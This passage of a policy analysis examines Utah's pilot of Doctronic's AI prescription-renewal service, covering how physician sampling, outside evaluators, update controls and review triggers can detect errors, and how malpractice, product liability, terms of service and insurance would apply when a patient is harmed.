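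The mix of drugs also affects how much physicians can learn from the review. Doctronic's formulary has 192 entries, so 250 patients with one request each would average 1.3 requests per entry. Most requests will be for common drugs such as statins, and physicians might see none for some of the riskier drugs. A clean record on statins is little evidence that the system handles a blood thinner such as apixaban safely. Counting each group of drugs separately is an improvement, provided the drugs in each group carry similar risks, which would rule out combining blood thinners with cholesterol tablets.

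### Why a clean record under review can mislead

While physicians approve every renewal, a pilot's safety record reflects the AI and the physicians together, so months without an injury are little evidence of what will happen when physicians stop. In the Utah results, physicians questioned 65 of every 720 recommended renewals. If one of those patients no longer needed the drug or had failing kidneys, the physician's question may have prevented an injury, but the safety record would not show that.

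The useful evidence is what the AI would have done alone, so the company should save the AI's decision on each request before a physician sees it. Outside doctors can then judge how much harm each decision would have caused. If they find that reviewers stopped five serious errors in 250 cases, the AI is not ready to work alone, even though no patient came to harm. If reviewers almost never changed anything important, and planted test cases showed that they were alert enough to notice errors, that is good evidence for withdrawing review.

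Some mistakes will go unnoticed under either arrangement because the patient left something out. Comparing a sample of renewals with the patients' full medical records would expose these mistakes. Doctronic could do this for patients who agree to share their records, though these patients may differ from those who refuse.

Harm also takes time to appear. A 90-day supply issued in the last week of Phase One could still be harming a patient three months later, after the next phase has begun. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy has left most outcome measures for later phases. Waiting makes sense for cost savings but less sense for bleeds, falls and hospital admissions, because the state needs those figures when it decides whether to end the review.

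The mix of patients may change too. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy acknowledged in its May memorandum that people who choose to use the service may differ from other patients in ways nobody yet understands. Early users of a chatbot that renews prescriptions may be younger and more comfortable with technology. If an insurer later sends its older members to the same service, the early error rate may not apply to them.

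### What a monthly sample would find

A monthly sample can reveal a fault only if it includes a bad renewal. If an AI makes 10,000 renewals a month and 10 are seriously wrong, a random 5% sample has about a 40% chance of including at least one of the ten, and a 10% sample has about a 65% chance.

If the fault persists, the chance that a 5% sample includes at least one bad renewal rises to about 79% after three months and 95% after six. By then, however, 60 patients have received seriously wrong renewals. Reviewers also have to recognise the error. If they miss half of the bad renewals they check, the chance of finding one in the first month falls to about 22% with a 5% sample and 40% with a 10% sample.

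Doctronic's pilot is much smaller than this, with 2,317 requests in nine months, or about 257 a month. If the AI approves 72% of them, it makes about 185 renewals a month, and a 5–10% sample would contain only 9 to 19. Even a year of clean samples at 19 a month would leave an upper limit of about 1.3%, no better than at the end of Phase One. A fixed percentage gives too little evidence for a small service and may require more reviews than necessary for a huge one. A minimum number of reviews each month would work better. At Doctronic's present size, that might mean clinicians continue to read every renewal.

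Reviewers can also learn much more from the same effort by concentrating on dangerous drugs. Suppose 500 of the 10,000 monthly renewals are for blood thinners and account for 6 of the 10 serious errors. A 5% random sample would contain 500 renewals, only about 25 of them for blood thinners. If physicians instead reviewed 300 blood-thinner renewals and 200 others, the chance of including at least one serious error would rise from 40% to more than 99%. The agreement's 5–10% rule doesn't require Doctronic to do this, but it doesn't prevent the company from reviewing more renewals.

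The agreement adds other checks in Phase Three, including a quarterly analysis of escalated cases and an annual review of performance and clinical outcomes. But the agreement lasts only 12 months unless the state extends it, so an annual review that starts after the first two phases could come too late to affect the pilot.

Doctronic also promises to have a language model check every conversation for safety problems. This costs little and covers the cases that no physician reads. But the model may accept the same plausible but incomplete history that misled the AI doing the renewal. The agreement doesn't list the model's alerts among the items that Doctronic must report each month. The state should ask for them, because a sudden rise could reveal a fault well before a patient complains.

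### Outside evaluators and incident reports

Utah announced outside evaluators along with its new health pilots on 5 October 2026, according to the headline of *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026). Independent reviewers matter more as physicians withdraw, because the company's own staff will see fewer cases and will have more to lose by finding a problem.

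Evaluators need to choose the cases themselves, because a company that selects its own examples can leave out embarrassing ones without falsifying anything. Evaluators should also judge each request before seeing the AI's decision, since the planted-error experiments show how easily a suggestion can sway an expert.

Nolla's contract, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), allows the company to share patient data with outside auditors that the state has vetted, but data about individuals must have identifying details removed. An auditor therefore can't look up whether a particular patient later went to hospital. Someone with access to names, such as a state health agency, would have to match the records first and then give the auditor the anonymous results.

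Publishing safety data could be another obstacle. In *Regulatory Relief for AI-in-Healthcare Products*, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy asks applicants how they will share data on safety and effectiveness with the public, researchers, auditors and the FDA. Applicants may also ask the office to keep trade secrets and sensitive commercial information confidential. A company may reasonably want to protect its source code, but the number of serious errors and the number of cases reviewers checked for them should not qualify as confidential.

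Incident reports are essential but will miss many injuries. A patient who faints on a blood-pressure drug may blame the heat and never report it. If patients or doctors report only one serious injury in ten, several could easily occur in a month without any being reported. The company should therefore contact a random group of patients a few weeks after each renewal and ask about side effects, hospital visits and whether they took the drug.

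Regulators also need to know how many renewals the reported injuries came from. Three injuries among 300 renewals would be a crisis, but three among 300,000 might be fewer than ordinary care produces. To make that comparison fairly, a regulator would have to compare patients of similar age and health taking the same drug.

### When the software changes

Evidence about an AI system can go out of date faster than a physician's licensing exam results, because the company can replace the model overnight. In its protocol, Doctronic promises to update its clinical guidelines regularly and to feed clinical outcomes back into the AI's training. These changes may make the system safer, but they also mean that evidence from Phase One may describe a version no longer in use.

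Doctronic already has a reason to change the system. After physicians judged 31% of escalations overly cautious, Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more medications.

It is hard to reduce unnecessary escalations without also losing necessary ones. In the example of 1,000 requests, the AI escalated 87 cases without good reason and 193 that a physician wanted to see. Suppose a looser setting approves all 87, but also 19 of the 193. The AI would now approve 826 requests instead of 720, and nearly one in five of the extra approvals would be a case that a physician wanted to see. The overall agreement rate might barely move. Utah's office seems aware of this risk. Its data sheet described overcaution as "appropriate and welcome" in a new system and said the office was not rushing to reduce it.

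Before releasing an update, the company should run it on stored cases and examine every decision that changes. This is cheap and would catch many faults, but it can't fully test an AI that asks different questions, because nobody knows how the earlier patients would have answered them. Trivial changes, such as correcting a spelling mistake on the website, need no further review, but a change to the questions, the model or the rules for escalation should send the affected drugs back to pre-issuance review for a set number of new patients.

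Changes can also come from outside the company. A new warning about a drug interaction can make a previously correct rule dangerous, and the way a pharmacy database records doses can change. The State of Utah's ideas for permanent regulation include monitoring for adverse outcomes and for model drift, a decline in performance as conditions change. This monitoring is just as necessary during a pilot.

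### When to bring the clinicians back

The Utah Department of Commerce says the state has "absolute authority" to modify or cancel Doctronic's pilot if the company misses its safety benchmarks. If Doctronic doesn't meet its obligations, the state can demand fuller reports and a plan to fix the problem, and the agreement lapses if the plan is inadequate. But the agreement doesn't specify what would return the pilot from sampling to full review. Without that middle step, officials may hesitate to act on an early warning, because ending the service would leave patients without a way to renew their tablets.

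The state has less control over Nolla, whose contract requires all parties to sign any change to the company's protocol. Nolla could therefore refuse a change that restored physician approval. Future agreements should let the state restore review immediately and argue about the details afterwards.

Full review of the affected drugs should return at once, without any statistical analysis, if a renewal may have contributed to a death or serious injury, if the company releases a major update without permission, or if the system loses access to the pharmacy database. Full review should also return if the escalation rate drops sharply without explanation. A fall from 28% to 15% might mean that the AI has improved, or that it no longer identifies complicated patients.

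Other triggers have to allow for chance. Suppose a service reviews 500 renewals a month and the state accepts a serious-error rate of 1 in 1,000. At that rate, reviewers would find one such error every two months on average. A trigger of two errors in the same month would bring back full review by chance in about 9% of months, or roughly once a year. With a trigger of three, false alarms would occur only about once every six years. If the true rate rose tenfold to 1%, a trigger of three would have about an 88% chance of detecting the increase within a month.

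If serious errors rose tenfold in a service with 10,000 monthly renewals, there would still be about 100 of them that month. Reviewers should investigate every serious error they find, and check similar renewals, without waiting for the third error. A formal trigger ensures that the state eventually acts even if reviewers conclude that each error was a one-off.

Restoring review also requires available doctors. Reviewing 10,000 renewals a month at two minutes each would take about 333 hours, the work of roughly two full-time doctors. A company that has dismissed its reviewers can't replace them immediately when a fault appears. The state should require it either to keep enough doctors on call or to stop accepting new requests while reviewers catch up, with an emergency supply for patients about to run out of medication. Any estimate of what autonomous care saves should include the cost of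 keeping doctors on standby.

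## Deciding who pays when a patient is harmed

Even a closely monitored service will injure some patients. American law gives them two main ways to claim compensation. A patient can sue for malpractice, arguing that a clinician fell below the standard of care, or for product liability, arguing that a company supplied a defective product. Both assume a doctor who makes the decisions and chooses the tools, so removing the doctor causes problems for each.

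Normally, the doctor who signs a prescription is responsible for it. In Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026), Michelle Mello says it is unclear whether the company behind an AI will have the same responsibility. Courts have not settled the question, "mostly because they have not been asked to yet".

### A bleed on a blood thinner

Suppose a 74-year-old woman takes 20 mg of rivaroxaban a day to prevent a stroke. A hospital blood test shows that she has developed kidney disease, so her dose should be reduced to 15 mg. The hospital's letter has not reached her, and the pharmacy database does not include test results. When an AI service like Doctronic's asks about changes in her health, she reports none, and the service renews the 20 mg tablets for 90 days. Seven weeks later she is in hospital with a bleeding stomach.

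If the woman's own doctor had renewed the tablets without opening the chart that contained her kidney result, she would have a fairly simple malpractice claim. When an AI renews them, it is less clear whom she should sue. As long as physicians approve every renewal, the obvious defendant is the one who approved hers. That physician would reply that the AI's notes contained no kidney result, and the woman would argue that a careful doctor would have asked for one.

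Once physicians stop reviewing prescriptions before they are issued, the named prescriber may never have seen the case. The woman would then have to argue that it was negligent to let an AI renew a blood thinner in the physician's name without a recent kidney test. She could also accuse the company of designing or running the service carelessly. Perrone reported in July that Doctronic expected to move to fully automated refills soon, so real cases may raise these questions before long.

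Both sides in a lawsuit could quote the May 2026 memorandum from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. The office proposed requiring current laboratory results for rivaroxaban, which suggests that a careful provider would check them. But it wrote that covering doctors often approve renewals with little individual review, which the defence could present as ordinary practice.

The Paragon Health Institute wants policymakers to clarify the rule for cases where an AI departs from the standard of care because it has better information and reasoning than a doctor, but the patient is harmed anyway. A doctor could defend such a decision as reasonable, but the legal test describes a reasonable person, so it is unclear how it would apply to an AI.

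In a product liability claim, the woman would have to prove that the system was defective, but not that anyone was careless. Her best argument is that the company could have designed the system to refuse to renew rivaroxaban without a recent kidney result. In many states, a court would ask whether a safer design was reasonably available, which is close to asking whether the company was negligent.

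She could also claim that the company failed to warn her that it could not see her hospital results. Makers of prescription drugs and devices can often defeat such a claim under the learned intermediary rule by showing that they warned the doctor. That defence is much weaker when no doctor is involved.

| | Malpractice | Product liability |
|---|---|---|
| Likely defendant | The physician who reviewed the renewal or whose name is on it, and possibly the company | The company |
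| What the woman must prove | Care below the standard | A defect in the design or the warnings |
| Her best argument | A careful clinician would have wanted a recent kidney test | The company could have made the system require one |
| The best reply | Doctors often renew without checking, and she reported no change | The software is not a product, or it was reasonably safe |

On either route, she must also prove that the wrong dose caused the bleed, which is difficult because blood thinners cause bleeding even at the right dose. Suppose, for illustration, that 3 in 100 patients like her have a serious bleed each year on 15 mg and 5 in 100 on 20 mg. The higher dose raises the risk by two-thirds, but it accounts for only two of every five bleeds among people who take it. A court usually requires proof that the error was more likely than not the cause, so she would lose on those figures alone.

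The legal route can also affect how much the patient receives. Utah limits damages for pain and suffering in malpractice cases to $450,000, and lawyers could argue over whether that limit protects a software company.

### What Utah's agreement leaves open

Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's agreement with Doctronic, injured patients keep their legal remedies. The agreement shields the named prescribers only from professional discipline, so a patient can still sue a physician who never saw her request.

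Doctronic must also cover any claims and losses that the pilot causes for the AI office and the licensing division. This protects taxpayers only to the extent that the company can pay, and it does not compensate patients. The agreement requires Doctronic to have adequate "financial resources" but sets no minimum level of insurance. Doctronic, LLC signed the agreement, whereas the company's terms of service are with Doctronic, Inc. Utah should confirm that Doctronic, LLC itself has the money and insurance to cover these claims and losses.

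Doctronic says in its protocol that it will log every decision point and make the logs available for review, which would help patients. In the rivaroxaban case, the logs could show whether the system asked about kidney disease and what the woman answered.

### The dispute over the terms of service

Doctronic's terms once put at risk the rights that the agreement preserved. In its May memorandum, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported that patients had to accept that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice". Under the terms, no doctor–patient relationship existed, and damages were capped at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater, which made the cap $200 for someone paying $4 per renewal.

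Doctronic's *Terms of Service* show that it has since made most of the changes the office proposed. The terms are undated, but an earlier version, apparently from June 2026, already contained the main changes.

| What the office proposed | Current terms for Utah renewals |
|---|---|
| Delete the denial of malpractice liability | Deleted |
| Stop denying a doctor–patient relationship | The patient has a relationship with the named physician |
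| Disapply the $200 or six-month cap | Disapplied, but liability now stops at the limits of the insurance held for the service |
| Revise related disclaimers and restrictions | The main disclaimers now cover only the free AI tool |

The changes put much of the responsibility on the named physician. Each renewal now counts as "the practice of medicine by that physician", even if the physician never reviewed it. A patient therefore has a doctor to sue, but that doctor may have had no chance to prevent the mistake. Physicians should find out whether Doctronic's insurance covers them before they agree to be named.

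Several clauses could still hurt patients. Doctronic excludes "consequential" damages as far as the law allows, and could try to use that exclusion against a claim for lost earnings. The terms also forbid users to give incorrect information. If a claim arises from a patient's "material breach" of the terms, the company may ask her to cover some of its costs, though not those caused by its own negligence. The woman on rivaroxaban gave a wrong answer about her health in good faith, but Doctronic could at least try to argue that she materially breached the terms. Utah should ask the company to limit the clause to deliberate lies.

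Patients must also take most disputes to a private arbitrator, one at a time, unless they opt out in writing within 30 days. Small claims can still go to court. Utah has special rules for arbitration agreements between patients and health care providers, so a court might refuse to enforce this one. If courts enforce it, patients injured by the same software fault could not bring a class action. Arbitration would also do little to settle the legal questions that Mello says courts have not yet faced.

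### Malpractice insurance for an AI

Doctronic has bought a malpractice policy that explicitly covers its AI. Company officials told Medical Economics that the policy is meant to hold the system to a standard comparable to a human clinician's. Doctronic's patient page, *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Program*, also mentions malpractice insurance. Neither source names the insurer or gives the policy's limits or exclusions, although the limits now determine the most a patient can recover from the company.

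Insurance limits that suit a doctor may be far too low for an AI. The Cicero Institute's model bill would require cover similar to a human specialist's, such as $1 million for each incident and $3 million in total. A doctor's mistakes usually harm one patient at a time, but a software fault can harm many at once. If a fault injured 20 people who each lost $300,000, their losses would come to $6 million. The policy would pay $3 million of that, or only $1 million if the insurer treated the fault as a single incident.

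The bill would also require a bond of at least $50,000 for claims that insurance does not cover, enough for about three $15,000 hospital stays. Its rule on late claims is better. Many malpractice policies cover only claims that patients make while the policy is active, so a company that closes can leave later claimants with nothing. Cicero would require extra insurance, called tail cover, that lasts until a year after the deadline for malpractice claims. Utah should require this too, because either side can end the Doctronic pilot at any time.

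### Courts, California and Congress

American courts disagree about when software is a product. In 2020, a federal appeals court held that an algorithm used in bail decisions was not a product under New Jersey law. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let a mother pursue product liability claims against Character.AI, whose chatbot her son had used before his suicide. The judge allowed those claims only to the extent that they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed. The parties later agreed to settle, so no appeals court reviewed the decision.

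A case about hospital software is closer to the rivaroxaban example. In 2022, a federal appeals court revived a lawsuit alleging that the confusing design of Cerner's system for entering doctors' orders contributed to a patient's brain injury after surgery. Hospital staff were involved in that case, so it doesn't settle how a court would treat an AI that prescribes alone.

Under a 2008 Supreme Court ruling, patients generally cannot sue under state law over the design or labelling of a device that has gone through the FDA's full approval process. Clearance based on similarity to an older device usually does not protect the company from these suits. Doctronic's system has apparently received neither approval nor clearance, so the company could not rely on this defence.

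Since January 2026, California has barred defendants that developed, modified or used an AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that something else caused the injury, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that another person was at fault. In the rivaroxaban case, a company could not argue that the model acted on its own, but it could point to the woman's wrong answer. Utah's narrower rule bars companies accused of consumer protection offences from arguing in their defence that generative AI committed the violation.

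Two bills in Congress would have opposing effects on AI developers' liability. The AI LEAD Act, from Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would treat AI systems as products and let injured people sue developers in federal court. The RISE Act, from Senator Cynthia Lummis, would protect developers from some lawsuits when a professional such as a doctor uses their AI, if the developers publish enough about how it works. That protection makes little sense for autonomous care, where no clinician is involved, although a company might argue that the named physician "used" the system. Each bill will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

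### Europe's new rules

The EU's new Product Liability Directive now counts software as a product, including AI that people use over the internet. A maker is liable for an injury caused by a defect even if it took reasonable care, and it cannot use its terms of service to avoid that liability. The directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and older products stay under the previous rules.

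The rules on evidence may help patients most. A court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence, and can presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. It can also presume a defect or a causal link if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the patient shows that the defect or link is likely. A European patient in the rivaroxaban case could ask the court for the company's logs and test results, though the company could still argue that she would have bled even on the lower dose.

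A company can also defend itself by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time. It generally cannot use the original release date to escape liability for defects caused by its later updates. Because EU drug law requires a qualified professional to issue prescriptions, the directive will probably matter sooner for software that reads X-rays or assesses moles than for AI prescribing.

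### Whether the maker should always pay

Michael Abramoff, who founded the company behind the first autonomous eye test, argues that makers of autonomous AI should accept liability for its mistakes when customers use it as intended. His company carries malpractice insurance for its system. The American Medical Association agrees that developers of autonomous clinical systems must accept liability for system failures and misdiagnoses. That position benefits the association's doctors, but it is sound because a family doctor who offers an eye test has no practical way to find or fix a fault in the algorithm.

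The Paragon Health Institute also expects the company to be liable when no clinician is involved, if someone proves error, negligence or an improper omission. It opposes strict liability, which would make a company pay for an injury no matter how careful it had been. It would rather have experts in AI, medicine and malpractice law help write a model law for the states.

Paragon has a point, because strict liability can penalise a safer service. Suppose doctors injure 10 patients in every 100,000 renewals and 2 of them win compensation, while an AI injures 5 and all 5 must be compensated. At $400,000 each, claims would cost $8 per renewal for the doctors and $20 for the AI. Strict product liability is usually less severe than this, since a patient still has to prove a defect.

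But Paragon's proposal could leave patients unable to prove negligence, because companies might be able to withhold the evidence. Paragon accepts that investigators may need to examine algorithms and data, yet the same paper recommends trade secrets as the preferred protection for many algorithms.

Under the Cicero Institute's bill, a licensed AI company would have a provider–patient relationship with anyone who reasonably relied on its service. It would therefore owe them a duty of care and have to meet the standard of a reasonable human provider. Its medical director would not be automatically liable for what the AI does. This is fairer than holding a named physician responsible for a case they have not seen.

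Other parts of the bill favour companies. During the trial period, it would limit a company's liability for pain and suffering if the company had substantially complied with the law, except in cases such as gross negligence. The company would still owe the full cost of medical care and lost earnings. Patients with no earnings to lose, such as a retired woman who bleeds on rivaroxaban, would bear most of the cost of the limit, because pain and suffering may make up much of their claims.

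Cicero would also require companies to store each version of their software for two years so that investigators could replay a decision. Some patients bring claims later than that, especially if they discover the cause of their harm late, so companies should keep each version for as long as their tail cover lasts.

A better rule would make the company the main defendant but still require the patient to show that the service made an error. The court would presume an error if the company could not produce the conversation, the software version and that version's test results. This would give companies a strong reason to keep good records without making them pay for every bleed in a patient on a blood thinner.

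### What claims add to the price

Liability adds to the cost of each renewal through insurance premiums and payments to patients. The expected cost of claims per renewal is the chance that the service seriously injures a patient, times the share of injured patients who are compensated, times the average cost of a paid claim. The table is based on an assumed average of $400,000 per paid claim, including legal fees.

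| Share of injured patients who are paid | 3 injuries per 100,000 renewals | 30 injuries per 100,000 renewals |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | $0.24 | $2.40 |
| 10% | $1.20 | $12.00 |
| 50% | $6.00 | $60.00 |

The lowest share may be the most realistic. The Harvard Medical Practice Study, which examined hospital care in New York in 1984, found that fewer than 2% of patients injured by negligence filed a claim. People who use an AI service may be even less likely to file one if they never connect their injury with a renewal.

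At that rate, a company has little financial reason to keep human review. In the earlier cost example, ending most review saved $4.50 per renewal. With 30 injuries per 100,000 renewals and 2% of injured patients receiving compensation, claims cost $2.40 per renewal, so review would not pay for itself even if it prevented every injury. If half the injured patients received compensation, review would pay for itself by preventing about one injury in 13.

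A low insurance premium is weak evidence that a service is safe, since it may mean only that few patients sue. Insurers also have almost no past claims against AI prescribers to base a price on. At Doctronic's current volume of about 3,000 requests a year, a $100,000 premium would add more than $30 to the cost of each request. A large national service would have more customers to share the cost, but it would also need much higher coverage limits.

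Utah could fix part of this problem without waiting for lawsuits by requiring a company to pay for a patient's hospital stay whenever independent reviewers found that an unsafe renewal had probably caused it. The company would then have to weigh those bills against what it saved by ending most review.
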